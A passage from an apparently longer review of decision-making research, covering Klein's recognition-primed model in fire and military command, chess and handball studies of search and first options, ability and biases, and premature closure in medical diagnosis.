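In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, the commander recognizes a situation as typical of a kind he has met many times, and this brings to mind an action that suits it. He then goes through some or all of these steps.

1. He matches the situation to a type. The match tells him what he can hope to achieve, which signs to watch, what should happen next and what to do.
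2. He takes the action that comes to mind first. If the case is simple or time is very short, he orders it at once.
3. If he has time, he imagines carrying out the action in this particular place.
4. If it works in his imagination, he uses it. If it has a fault, he amends it. If he cannot mend the fault, he drops it and tries the next most typical action.
5. If events contradict what he expected, he looks again and asks what type of situation he is really in.

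*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) describes a reported fire in a four-storey apartment building. The commander saw no smoke from the front, but through a basement window he saw that the laundry chute was alight. He judged that the fire had only just begun to climb the chute. Crews should attack a fire in a vertical shaft from above, so he sent hoses to the first and second floors. The crews reported that the fire had already passed them. Back at the front, he saw smoke under the roof and pictured the fire reaching the fourth floor and spreading along the corridor. This was now a different type of situation, so he called for a second unit and told his crews to stop fighting the fire and search for people. Everyone got out, though the fire gutted the building.

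Both times, he recognized the situation and thought of only one action. When he arrived, he did not consider evacuating the building. Evacuating might have been better, or it might have let a small fire grow while his crew knocked on doors.

Another commander had to free an unconscious driver from a crashed car with jammed doors. His crew shouted for the hydraulic cutters, the standard tool. He noticed that the roof supports had snapped and wondered if the crew could push the roof off and lift the driver out. He spent a few seconds picturing this, including the angle of the lift and how to support the driver's back. He ran through it again, found nothing wrong and gave the order, and the plan worked.

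In a rescue at a highway overpass, the commander had to consider more options. A woman had jumped from the road and was hanging, barely conscious, across the metal supports of a sign, while two of the crew held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the usual harness, but it fastens at the front and she was face down. He imagined his crew turning her over and saw that this would endanger them all. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, missing a simple way to use it differently. Finally he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which they can fasten from behind. He took less than a minute and never compared one piece of equipment with another.

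But ladder belts fit a firefighter in a thick coat, and the woman was slender. She slipped through the belt and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realized afterwards that he should have tied a rope to her wrists. This had never occurred to him, because firefighters no longer thought of ropes as a main rescue tool, and comparing the ideas he did have more carefully would not have produced it.

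### The floor that collapsed

Expectations are most useful when they turn out to be wrong. In one incident, an officer led his men into a burning house and found what looked like the main fire at the back. He sprayed it with a hose, but the water had less effect than he expected, so he backed off and tried again. Then he noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He did not understand what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed within a minute of their leaving. The main fire was in the basement, which he had not suspected.

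The commander credited a "sixth sense" for his decision to pull his crew out. Klein and colleagues explain that he was reacting to a mismatch. In the house fires he knew, heat, noise and the effect of water went together, and here they didn't. He could choose well without working out where the fire was, because leaving would have done little harm if he was wrong, while staying could have killed his crew.

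The story illustrates the model well but is weak evidence for it. Officers probably remember a hunch that saved a crew much better than the times they cleared a building and nothing happened, and the researchers had asked for unusual incidents.

### Counting the decisions

In interviews of about two hours each, an officer recounted an incident from start to finish. The interviewers then went back through it with him, building a timeline and marking every point where he could have acted differently. They found 156 such points in 32 incidents. The officers had matched the situation to a type at 127 of them, compared options at 18, and invented an option at 11. They took less than a minute over about 78 per cent of these decisions.

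The researchers also rated how urgent each decision was. The figures below leave out a fire at an oil pumping station, which was unlike the others.

| Time pressure | Matched to a type | Compared options | Invented an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire might get worse | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| Close to losing control | 47 | 5 | 3 |
| Lives in danger | 35 | 0 | 2 |

If officers rarely compare options because comparing takes time, they should do it more often when they have more time. They did so slightly more often, comparing options in 5 of the 40 decisions where the fire might get worse and in none of the 37 where lives were in danger. These numbers are small, though, and it is more striking that officers still relied on matching in 33 of the 40 less urgent decisions, when they may have had minutes to spare.

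Even when officers compared options, they calculated little. One who had to get a firefighter into an attic chose a ladder over what was left of the burned staircase because the ladder was safer. Others chose the quicker option. This is close to take-the-best, which also decides on one reason, except that nobody had ranked the reasons by how well they predict success.

The figure of 127 warrants caution. The officers described their thoughts from memory, and 11 of the 32 incidents had happened more than three years earlier. Two people usually attended each interview and colleagues read through one another's coding, but the researchers never formally measured agreement between coders. They studied how officers decided and did not score whether the decisions were right.

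The way the interviewers counted decisions may matter most. Officers often could not think of any alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes suggested an option themselves. If they could find an alternative, they counted the moment as a decision, and because the officer had not considered that alternative, they classified the decision as made by matching. An interviewer who is good at thinking up foolish alternatives will therefore record more decisions made by matching.

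Officers may also have compared options without being aware of it. Klein replied that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims this, which is fair, but the interviews cannot rule it out. Two features of the study should have made comparisons easier to find. The interviewers asked first about rules and comparisons, turning to other accounts only when the officers rejected these, and they chose difficult incidents. Klein and colleagues offered their results as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model, which seems about right.

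### A fire nobody had seen before

The pumping station moved oil and gas from the south of the United States to the Midwest. In the middle of winter, one of its huge tanks ruptured and the oil caught fire, with flames more than 50 feet high. Fire companies came from six small towns. They had no water on site and very little foam, and none of them had dealt with anything like it. They tried things for two days and then spent the third only planning. The officer in charge said, "our heads were like stone."

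Here the officers deliberated far more. The researchers identified 22 decisions, of which officers made 10 by matching, 8 by comparing options and 4 by inventing one. The study's text gives the share of deliberate decisions as roughly 59 per cent, but in its table comparisons alone make up 36 per cent, and comparisons and inventions together 55 per cent. Either share is far above the 7 per cent at the other fires, where officers compared options in only 10 of 134 decisions.

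The pumping station crews also had more time, but their lack of experience probably contributed to the difference as well. A rough way to control for time is to look only at the decisions in the table that the researchers placed in the same moderate band of urgency. Among these, officers at the pumping station compared options in 7 of 16, and officers at other fires did so in 5 of 40. It may also have mattered that several chiefs were deciding together, because people in a group have to say their options aloud.

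Comparing options did not help the local crews much, because they did not know which ones were good. The fire took a week to contain, and Klein and colleagues credit the success largely to consultants who had fought fires of this size and saw at once what to do.

### Experts, novices and engineers

Klein's group later counted decisions in other settings and reported in the 1993 collection how often people used recognition in each.

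| Decision-makers | Decisions | Share made by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders, founding study | 156 | 80% |
| Experienced fire commanders, follow-up | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, follow-up | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The share of decisions that experienced fire commanders made by recognition was 80 per cent in the founding study and 58 per cent in the follow-up. It fell because the founding study included trivial decisions, while the follow-up took only non-routine ones. The lower figure is the better guide to decisions that would challenge an expert. It may be a little low, because any sign that a commander had compared two options, even briefly, counted against recognition. The later studies also included a formal check, in which coders agreed on 87 to 94 per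 cent of cases.

Experienced commanders relied on recognition more than novices did, as the model predicts, but with so few decisions, the 12-point gap could easily be due to chance. The tank platoon leaders, who were cadets in their first ten days of training, also fit the prediction, although they were doing a different job.

The engineers had no time pressure but still used recognition for 60 per cent of difficult decisions. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that commanders use recognition only because they are in a hurry. Either the first design the engineers thought of was usually good enough that further thought wasn't worthwhile, or people who know a field well tend to work this way whether or not they have time.

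### Filming commanders at work

Researchers rely less on commanders' memories if they can watch the decision. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015), in *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, used helmet cameras to film 23 British fire commanders at 33 incidents. Two of the researchers, both experienced incident commanders, coded the film for whether the commander was assessing the situation, forming a plan or carrying one out. Under official British guidance, commanders should do these things in that order.

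In 27 of the 33 incidents, the commander went straight from assessing the situation to acting. On film, commanders assessed the situation about 41 times per incident on average and acted 17 times, but planned fewer than 6 times. They rarely talked about how the situation might develop. The two coders agreed on more than 95 per cent of the sequence in the three excerpts they both scored.

Cohen-Hatton and colleagues sorted the incidents by danger and urgency. In one urgent incident, a fire was burning in a house where someone had reportedly been locked in. In one low-risk incident, storm-damaged metal hung over an area already closed to the public, and the commander could take as long as he liked. The pattern was much the same in every group, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that commanders skip planning only to save time. However, each group had only 9 to 13 incidents, so a modest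 difference could have gone unnoticed.

A camera cannot record a plan that a commander forms silently, so the researchers watched the film with each commander within a day and used his comments to check their coding. But a commander who moves straight from assessment to action has not necessarily considered only one option, and he might be acting from habit as much as from skilled recognition. Commanders with more years in their post were no more likely to move straight to action, which gives the model no support. However, nearly all the commanders did this so often that there was little room for experience to increase the rate. The researchers did not judge whether the decisions were good.

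Larger groups with more time do not seem to compare options much either. In Britain, senior people from the emergency services, health bodies and government agencies meet as a Strategic Coordinating Group to direct the response to a major emergency. Their official procedure includes identifying options, but Wilkinson (2020), in *Understanding how groups make strategic decisions in emergencies*, analysed video of such groups in simulated disasters and found that every group rarely considered alternatives.

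### Prompting commanders to plan

If commanders act without planning because they don't have time to plan, training should make little difference. Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2015), in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue Environments*, gave commanders about an hour of training. Half practised the usual guidance, and the others practised asking themselves three questions before acting: why they were doing this, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefits were worth the risks.

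All the commanders then ran simulated incidents, 46 in virtual reality, 10 on a training ground with real crews and 24 at a house that the researchers had set on fire. Those with the standard training mostly went straight from assessing the situation to acting, as commanders did at real incidents. Those who had practised the questions formed a plan much more often. After assessing the situation, they were more likely to plan than to act in virtual reality, and about equally likely to do either in the other two settings.

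The extra planning did not significantly slow the commanders' responses to surprises, such as a failed water supply. At the burning house, the commanders who had practised the questions took 2.7 seconds on average and the others 1.5. With 24 people, a gap of that size could be due to chance, but the experiment does not rule out a real delay.

The trial undermines the idea that experienced commanders cannot plan under pressure. It does not show that planning helps them, since Cohen-Hatton and Honey acknowledge that they do not know whether the decisions improved. Commanders who have just practised explaining their reasons may also just be voicing more of what they were already thinking, though that could still be useful to their crews.

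In *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021) gave 43 commanders, who averaged 16 years in command, two simulated incidents that had something closer to a right answer. In one, five young children had fallen down a remote sinkhole, and the guidance allowed commanders to depart from the standard procedure to save life. In the other, a fire in one flat of a tower block posed little danger to anyone, and commanders had no reason to depart from the procedure. Eighteen commanders departed from it only at the flat fire, five only at the sinkhole, five at both and fifteen at neither.

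At the familiar fire, some commanders sent in one crew without the second crew that should protect its escape route, perhaps because they had seen many such fires go well. At the strange and more stressful incident, most kept to the standard procedure and called for specialists. This is the reverse of what the guidance intends. Keeping to the procedure at the second incident was less clearly a mistake, because one of the bolder choices was to lower a firefighter into the hole on equipment that could not bring him back up.

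### Command in war

Naval officers defending a ship against aircraft have minutes or less to decide whether a blip on a screen is a threat. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, studied these officers on American cruisers fitted with Aegis, a combined radar and missile system. To judge what was happening, commanders and their tactical officers matched events to ones they had met before in 87 per cent of cases. In 12 per cent, they built a story to explain events that fitted nothing they knew. When choosing what to do, they recognized which tactic the rules of engagement called for in 94 per cent of cases.

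This evidence supports Klein less strongly than it appears to, because the officers were not drawing only on their own experience. Other people had worked out the tactics beforehand, with time to consider alternatives, and the officers had to recognize which one applied. Recognition let them use that analysis quickly, but it also made their choice of tactic depend almost entirely on identifying the aircraft correctly.

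In the 1993 collection, Klein discusses a case in which this went wrong. In 1973, a Libyan airliner strayed over Sinai, which Israel then occupied. An Israeli general was at first willing to believe it was lost, but then it seemed to prepare to land and instead turned west. He tried to imagine an innocent pilot doing this and couldn't, so he concluded that the flight was not innocent and had his fighters force it down. It crashed, killing more than 100 people. Klein writes that even in hindsight it is hard to name a better way of deciding.

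The general could have asked what each choice would lead to if he had misread the situation. Letting a hostile plane escape would have been bad, but forcing down an innocent one could kill everyone on board. Both he and the officer in the house with the weak floor had met something they could not explain. The officer concluded that he did not understand the fire and chose an action that was safe whatever the cause, while the general took what he could not explain as evidence of one particular cause.

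Klein himself warns against relying on recognition for every decision in war. He argues that commanders writing a battle order need a workable plan quickly, but that anticipating the enemy requires searching for the worst thing the enemy might do. A commander who stops at the first plausible enemy plan can deceive himself. The US Army nevertheless included parts of this research in its 2003 manual on command.

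### When to trust a commander's intuition

Klein had studied experts who succeeded, while Kahneman had spent his career on confident judgements that turned out wrong. They spent several years working out where they disagreed and published the result in 2009 as *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They agreed that an intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold. First, the environment must be regular enough that observable signs reliably indicate what will happen next or what an action will achieve. Second, the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it deserves trust.

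House fires meet the first condition fairly well. If a crew's water is reaching the heart of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. At a factory fire in the founding study, the smoke stayed dark, and the commander concluded that the fire was deeper inside. An officer who has watched how smoke responds to water at hundreds of fires has had the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. The crews at the pumping station lacked such feedback, however many years they had served.

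The second condition may be getting harder to meet. Cohen-Hatton and Honey note that British fire services attend fewer incidents than they used to, so commanders get less practice, and they suggest simulations as a partial replacement. The problem is worse for soldiers, since an officer may train for decades without fighting a war. Kahneman and Klein thought that war, like poker, can be regular enough for skill to matter even though the outcome of a battle is uncertain. But peacetime officers learn mainly from exercises, and the value of those lessons depends on how well the designers anticipated the next enemy.

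Even when these conditions are met, a commander finds out whether his action worked but seldom finds out what would have happened if he had done something else. If he puts out a fire with an adequate method, he remembers it as a success and will use it again. He can become very reliable at finding actions that work without learning that better ones exist. The commander at the overpass learned about the rope because his belt failed in front of him, and he might have gone on using ladder belts if it had held.

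### Is the first good option satisficing?

Klein presents recognition as a kind of satisficing, because the commander looks for the first option that works, not the best one. He also thinks it fills a gap in Simon's account. Simon explained when people stop searching, but not how they can expect to find a workable option without first listing many. In Klein's view, experience makes a workable option one of the first they think of.

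The rescue at the overpass fits Simon's procedure closely. The commander considered actions one at a time, asked only whether each would work, and stopped at the first that seemed to. When a commander instead gives an order the moment he recognizes a fire, he considers no other action and tests nothing against a standard, which is closer to a well-learned habit than to satisficing. Klein and colleagues counted both kinds of decision as matching, so their figures do not show how many of the 127 decisions were satisficing in Simon's sense.

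A further difficulty is that a commander whose first idea is usually the best may be maximizing when he acts on it, like Weitzman's Pandora when her first prize makes the other boxes not worth opening. Suppose that finding a second idea takes half a minute, during which the fire destroys 3 per cent of the building. An expert's second idea would beat his first only one time in five, and then by 10 per cent of the building on average. Looking for it would save an average of 2 per cent, less than the delay would destroy, so he should act. A novice's second idea might be better half the time, and by 20 per cent. Looking for it would save an average of 10 per cent, so he should keep thinking. Both use the same rule, but the expert considers fewer options because his first ones are better.

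Losses from further thinking would then explain many of the findings, including the greater use of comparison among novices and at the pumping station. They explain less well why some commanders went straight to action when they had plenty of time. If thinking made the result only 1 per cent worse, the expert in the example should look for a second idea. He might still be right not to if his first ideas are better than I have supposed, but none of the fire studies measured how good the first ideas were. Chess researchers can measure this because a computer can score every move.

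The rope that nobody thought of and the chiefs who could not tell what to do about the oil give the limits explanation some support. In both cases, people failed to think of a good option, which is different from being unable to weigh the options they had. An hour's training got experienced commanders to plan more, so they had not been doing all the thinking they could. The environment explanation requires that a commander who compares options would choose worse even if the fire did not spread while he decided. To test that, researchers would have to give commanders unlimited time on a simulated incident with a known best action, ask half of them to list alternatives before choosing, and score their choices.

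## Whether better decision-makers search more or less

In chess, researchers can measure both players' skill and the quality of their moves. Players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. A player rated 100 points above her opponent should win about 64 per cent of the time. Researchers can therefore check whether stronger players choose better moves because they search more, or whether their knowledge lets them choose well with less search.

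A player can search more by considering more candidate moves for her next turn, following each of them further ahead, or examining more positions in total. Where she searches also matters, because examining fifty positions on a promising attack may be more useful than examining five hundred on a hopeless one. She may need little search of any kind if her first idea is usually the best.

The three explanations of early stopping make different predictions. If players stop because further thought isn't worth the time, they should think longest where thinking helps most. If fuller analysis makes choices worse, their first idea should be better than the one they reach after more thought. If they stop because they cannot do better, they should keep missing good moves even when they have time and are trying to find them.

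### Thinking aloud over one position

In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978, an English edition of a 1946 book), the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud as they chose a move. His five grandmasters, who were among the best players in the world, chose much better moves than his five "experts" (players just below master level). Yet they examined about as many positions and looked only slightly further ahead. Simon and his colleagues took this as evidence that strong players win by recognizing familiar patterns, which lets them find a good move after examining fewer than a hundred positions.

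De Groot's groups were small, so he could easily have missed a real difference. In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) gave De Groot's main position to 48 Swiss players, who had up to 30 minutes each. He graded their moves from 0 for a losing move to 5 for a winning one. The depths below count each side's move separately.

| Players | Grade of move | Minutes taken | Candidate moves | Positions examined | Average depth |
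|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot's grandmasters (5) | 4.8 | 9.6 | 4.2 | 35 | 5.4 |
| De Groot's experts (5) | 2.6 | 12.8 | 3.4 | 31 | 4.8 |
| Swiss masters (12) | 4.6 | 11.3 | 3.2 | 58 | 5.0 |
| Swiss experts (12) | 3.3 | 14.9 | 4.8 | 58 | 4.6 |
| Swiss class A (12) | 2.3 | 18.5 | 6.5 | 57 | 3.7 |
| Swiss class B (12) | 2.5 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 34 | 2.9 |

The Swiss masters did not examine reliably more positions than the weaker players, but they considered fewer candidate moves than the class A players and looked further ahead than the class B players. Depth rose modestly, by about 0.6 of a move for every 200 rating points. After following a candidate move for a while, masters tended to go straight back to it and follow it again, 4.9 times on average. Class A players did this 2.4 times, and more often switched to another move and came back to the first one later.

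Search explains only part of the masters' advantage. Players' ratings accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in the quality of their moves, and still accounted for 18 per cent after Gobet controlled for how many positions they had examined and how far ahead they had looked. He suggests that much of the rest comes from recognizing patterns, though he did not measure that directly.

Stronger players may also be better at knowing when to stop searching. The player who looked furthest ahead, 23 moves, was in class A. Gobet suspects that he kept going because he could not judge the positions he was imagining until he reached a very simple endgame. A master can often see that a position is winning without playing it out.

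### Harder positions

De Groot's position may have been too easy to make masters search hard, since looking nine moves ahead is enough to see that White is winning. Using difficult positions, Campitelli and Gobet (2004) found that stronger players examined many more positions, examined them faster and looked much further ahead. Strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. When the same researchers allowed at most ten seconds for a decision, players behaved much as recognition theories predict. Campitelli and Gobet conclude that strong players can search extensively or rely on recognition, and choose according to the task.

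Connors, Burns and Campitelli, in *Expertise in complex decision making*, repeated de Groot's study with 22 players, including six grandmasters and five international masters, who rank just below grandmasters. These two groups searched faster than the weaker players, but the results otherwise supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

The best chess players sometimes search less than players a little below them. Gobet describes a study by the Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma in which players had ten minutes to solve tactical problems. Masters examined 52 positions on average and looked 5.1 moves ahead, while an international master and a grandmaster examined 23 and looked 3.6 moves ahead. With so few top players, the difference could be chance, but Gobet offers a plausible explanation. Experience teaches a player which moves go with which patterns, which makes her search quicker and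 deeper. It also teaches her to judge how good a position is, which makes search less necessary. If she learns the moves first, her search will grow as she improves and then shrink.

Skill therefore does not have a fixed effect on the amount of search. This is hard to reconcile with any theory that defines experts as people who analyse more, or as people who analyse less. It fits the cost explanation well, since strong players searched much more in difficult positions than in de Groot's easier one.

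### What practice changes

People can leave out a great deal when they think aloud. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) instead inferred how far ahead people look from the moves they chose in a game where two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. Their computer model scores a position by counting features such as unfinished rows, then looks ahead along the most promising lines of play and drops the poor ones. Like people, it sometimes overlooks a feature. They fitted the model to each person's moves to estimate how far ahead that person planned, how often she overlooked something and how well she judged positions.

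The researchers followed 30 people through five sessions. The players improved by about 90 rating points, enough to win roughly 63 per cent of games against their earlier selves. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less. The players' judgement of positions did not improve. By the last session, they were planning about one move further ahead than in the first, even though they were playing faster. Planning and attention also improved among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. These users' judgement improved too, probably because it was worse to begin with.

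The participants were becoming competent at a new game, and a hundred games is very little practice by chess standards, so the study is better evidence about the early stages of skill than about masters. The depth estimates also depend on the model, which stops searching at random. People stop more sensibly, and van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the model's estimate of four to six moves too high. Estimated depth still increased with practice when they changed the stopping rule.

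They also gave 30 people a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move. With 20 seconds, people planned about 0.6 moves further ahead than with 5, but they did not play better. The researchers attribute this to players overlooking features more often when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of planning further ahead. The experiment could have missed a small gain, but it gives a reason not to treat depth as a measure of quality, since a person may look further along a line of play that she has misread from the start.

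### Spending time where it helps

*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefits and drawbacks of thinking in 12.5 million Lichess games. Each player has a clock that runs while she thinks, and she loses if it runs out.

They used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much thinking improves the chance of winning. In each position, they compared the chance of winning after the move Stockfish chose with a minimal search and after the move it chose with a deep one. If both searches led to the same move, the gain from thinking was zero. If the deep search found a way out of a trap, the gain might be 40 percentage points.

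Players thought longer when thinking was worth more. In games with 60 seconds a side, they spent about 0.67 seconds more on a move when the gain from thinking was 40 points than when it was zero. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more. Both are about 1 per cent of the starting time. The link was stronger among better players, although Russek and colleagues describe this difference as modest.

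A player cannot know in advance what thinking will reveal, so the researchers also calculated how much she should have expected to gain from it, given how uncertain the leading moves looked at first. This expected gain predicted thinking time better than the actual gain did. Players thought longer in positions where their first choice might well have been wrong, even when it turned out to be right.

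The cost of thinking for five seconds was measured as the drop in how often players won from a given position when they had five fewer seconds left. This cost rose faster and faster as players used more time, and was higher when they had little left. Players behaved as someone who took this cost into account would. They spent more time as the gain from thinking rose, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and they spent more time in longer games.

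The players also departed from the ideal in how they paced their games. They should have sped up steadily as their clocks ran down, but they played fastest at the start and end and slowest in between. Fast early moves make sense if players have memorized their openings, but players also moved at different speeds in different formats, even with the same position and time left. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a typical pace for each format over thousands of games and reuse it out of habit instead of calculating how long to spend on each move.

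The study does not establish that players think for the right amount of time overall. The researchers had to choose a factor for converting the program's effort into human seconds, so they could compare only the shape of the pattern. Players might also slow down in difficult positions simply because those positions are confusing. Even so, this is the best evidence for the cost explanation from experienced people at their own game, because the researchers did not infer the cost from the behavior it was meant to explain.

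Stronger players also avoid wasting time on choices that hardly matter. According to *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), players rated 2000 or more think longest in fast games when the evaluation gap between moves is about a tenth of a pawn. The best move is easier to see when the gap is much larger, and choosing the wrong move makes little difference when it is smaller.

### How good is the first idea?

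Klein's model of recognition requires that the first option an experienced person thinks of is usually good. Klein, Wolf and colleagues tested this in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (1995) by asking players to think aloud and having strong players grade the moves. The first moves that came to mind were much better than random legal moves would have been. This supports Klein's model, but a good first move may still be worse than the move a player would find by thinking longer.

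In 2012, Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave chess players tactical problems with a clear best move and compared the move they first preferred with the one they chose after thinking. Both experts and weaker players chose better moves after thinking, on both easy and hard problems. Experts who act on their first idea therefore tend to play worse moves than they could, at least in positions like these, though doing so may still be right when time is short.

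The strongest players may lose less by deciding quickly. In Medvegy and colleagues' *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), 34 chess players had 15 seconds to choose a move, another 45 to list alternatives and then four minutes to make a final choice. The extra time improved the choices of players just below master level but not those of the masters, whose first and final choices were both better. However, there were only ten masters and four positions, so a small gain from thinking longer could easily have gone undetected.

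Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, gave the same positions to 92 players, most of them weaker. The players listed 2.2 moves on average and kept their first choice only 37 per cent of the time. Their first moves were not reliably better than their later ones. Raab and colleagues conclude that intuitive choices were no worse than considered ones, but this is hard to reconcile with their average grades, which rose from 2.3 under time pressure to 2.9 without it, on a scale with a top grade of 5.

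They had also predicted that stronger players would list fewer moves, but found the reverse. In the two tactical positions, the correlation between a player's rating and the number of moves listed ranged from 0.25 to 0.46, depending on the type of rating. This is compatible with Gobet's finding that masters consider fewer candidates, because Gobet's players were choosing a move in their own way, while Raab's had to write down whatever else came to mind. Strong players may be able to think of more good moves but see no need to do so when choosing one.

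### Taking the first option in handball

These chess experiments took their method from a handball study in which Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab (2003) showed players attack videos that stopped at a critical moment. The players named the first action they thought of for the player with the ball, listed others, and then picked the best. According to Medvegy and colleagues, players stopped after three or four options and chose the first more than 60 per cent of the time. Later options were worse on average. Johnson and Raab proposed that people in such situations follow a rule called *take-the-first*, choosing one of the first options they think of.

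This could support the environment explanation, because a player who thinks of more options has more chances to pick a bad one. Suppose his first idea is better than his second 70 per cent of the time, but when he compares the two, he picks the better one only 60 per cent of the time. He would then choose better by always taking his first idea than by comparing, even with unlimited time.

A player whose comparisons were right 80 per cent of the time should compare his options. Reliable comparison may be why extra thought helps in tactical chess, since a chess player can check an idea by working out the replies, while a handball player has to guess what the defenders will do. The first idea is hard to improve on when a person's judgement of his options is no more reliable than the order in which they occur to him.

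As with the shop manager's readings, the comparison would not harm an ideal reasoner. In 46 of every hundred choices, the second idea would look better to him, but in 28 of those 46 the first would really be better. He would realize this and keep the first. The simple rule helps people who would otherwise trust their second thoughts too much. The handball results are also less secure than those from chess, because no program could work out the best option and the researchers had to rely on expert ratings.

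### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Searching longer does not help much if the searcher keeps returning to the same option. In two studies published in 2008, the psychologists Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet asked strong chess players to find the shorter of two ways to force checkmate. One was a well-known sequence that took five moves, and the other was less familiar but took three. Many players saw the familiar sequence and missed the shorter one.

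The players were much better at finding the other solution when the researchers changed the position slightly so that the familiar sequence no longer worked. The familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, or some 600 rating points. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung* effect, from a German word for a mental set.

In the second study, the researchers tracked players' eye movements. After finding the familiar solution, players said they were looking for a better one, but they kept looking mostly at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

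These players had time and were trying to improve on their first solution, so they were not satisficing. Neither the time and effort that thinking takes nor a well-chosen simple rule explains their failure. This is the clearest support in chess for the limits explanation, but the limit is on where players look rather than on how much they can compute. More time might have helped them less than a reason to look elsewhere, which someone who had not seen the first solution could have given them.

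In a real game, either checkmate wins. Gobet reports that masters in Saariluoma's studies also usually chose a familiar checkmate over a shorter one. This habit is sensible when a player wants only to win and can trust a sequence she knows, but it is harmful when the familiar option is only adequate and the unfamiliar one is much better. The commander at the overpass, who never thought of a rope, may have been in a similar position.

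Practice does not always make this worse. Bilalić and colleagues found that stronger players were less prone to the effect. Although experience could make players more set in their ways, very strong players also know more patterns, so a better solution is more likely to be familiar to them.

### Intelligence, numeracy and simple rules

Chess skill depends more on knowledge of chess than on general ability. If people use simple rules because they lack the mental capacity for anything better, people with higher general ability should also use them less. In 2003, the psychologist Arndt Bröder tested this with a simulated stock market, in which people could gather information about companies before choosing between them. In some versions of the market, the simple rule take-the-best earned more than a method that weighed all the information. People with higher intelligence scores were more likely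 to use take-the-best in those versions.

This result conflicts with a simple version of the limits explanation, in which heuristics substitute for intelligence, and suggests that ability helps people notice which rule suits the situation. But the market was artificial and gave people repeated choices of the same kind, so Bröder's result is good evidence that intelligence helps people adapt to feedback, and weaker evidence about one-off decisions such as buying a company.

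Ability can also lead people to consider more before they decide. Edward Cokely and Colleen Kelley (2009) asked people to think aloud while choosing between gambles, and measured their numeracy (skill with numbers and probabilities), working memory and ability to resist impulsive answers. If the choice were between $50 for certain and a 40 per cent chance of $200, the gamble would be worth 0.4 × 200 = $80 on average. People with higher scores more often chose the option with the higher average value, but they rarely calculated it. Instead, they made a larger number of simple observations, such as that 40 per cent is nearly half, or that $200 is four times as much as $50.

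In this experiment, the better decision-makers searched more, but they considered simple reasons and stopped well short of a full calculation. The cost explanation easily accounts for this. If each extra observation takes a numerate person less effort, she should make more of them before she stops. The limits explanation could also account for it, since less numerate people may not have known which observations to make. To separate the two, researchers could pay people more for good choices and see whether the less numerate then thought of as many reasons as the others.

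In 2008, Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported seven studies of university students in which many well-known biases were unrelated to cognitive ability. More able students were about as likely as others to choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes were described as gains or losses, to continue with something because they had already paid for it, and to judge an argument by whether it supported their own side. In a further experiment, more able students did avoid other errors more often, such as accepting an invalid argument because they believed its conclusion, which suggests that the students varied enough in ability for a link to appear.

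Stanovich and West explain the difference by what avoiding a bias requires. A person has to know a better way to reason, notice that the problem calls for it, and have the capacity to carry it out. Ability helps mostly with the last of these. In many of the studies where ability made no difference, each student saw only one version of the problem, so nothing suggested that the wording mattered. A student who read about lives saved, for example, had no reason to imagine the same problem in terms of deaths.

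These were short written problems outside any field the students had practised, so they are weaker evidence about commanders or doctors than the chess studies are. But the students' difficulty is similar to that of the chess players who kept looking at the wrong squares. Even a very able person will probably stop at her first answer if she sees nothing wrong with it, and more time will not help unless something prompts her to use it.

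## Stopping too soon in medical diagnosis

Suppose a doctor examines a patient with chest pain and a cough. She thinks of pneumonia, sees a shadow on the X-ray and prescribes antibiotics. If the real cause is a blood clot in the lung, which can also leave a shadow, the antibiotics will not help and the patient may die.

A fire commander can reasonably use the first plan he expects to work, because several plans might put out the same fire. But a diagnosis of pneumonia doesn't help a patient with a clot, however well it fits the symptoms. A doctor can instead settle for a level of certainty. She might stop investigating once she is 95 per cent sure, because another scan takes time, costs money and exposes the patient to radiation. Her aspiration level is then a probability, and the worry is that doctors often stop before reaching a sensible one.

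### Premature closure and similar errors

*Premature closure* means accepting a diagnosis before adequately verifying it. *Avoiding Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* (2020), an article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, defines it as ending the diagnostic process before obtaining all the relevant information. Read literally, this definition would cover almost every diagnosis, since a doctor can nearly always order another relevant test. Doctors must therefore judge how much verification is adequate, which is hard.

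*Satisfaction of search* is a narrower term from radiology for missing a further abnormality after finding a first one. The first finding may be correct, as when a radiologist reports a broken rib but overlooks a small tumour beside it.

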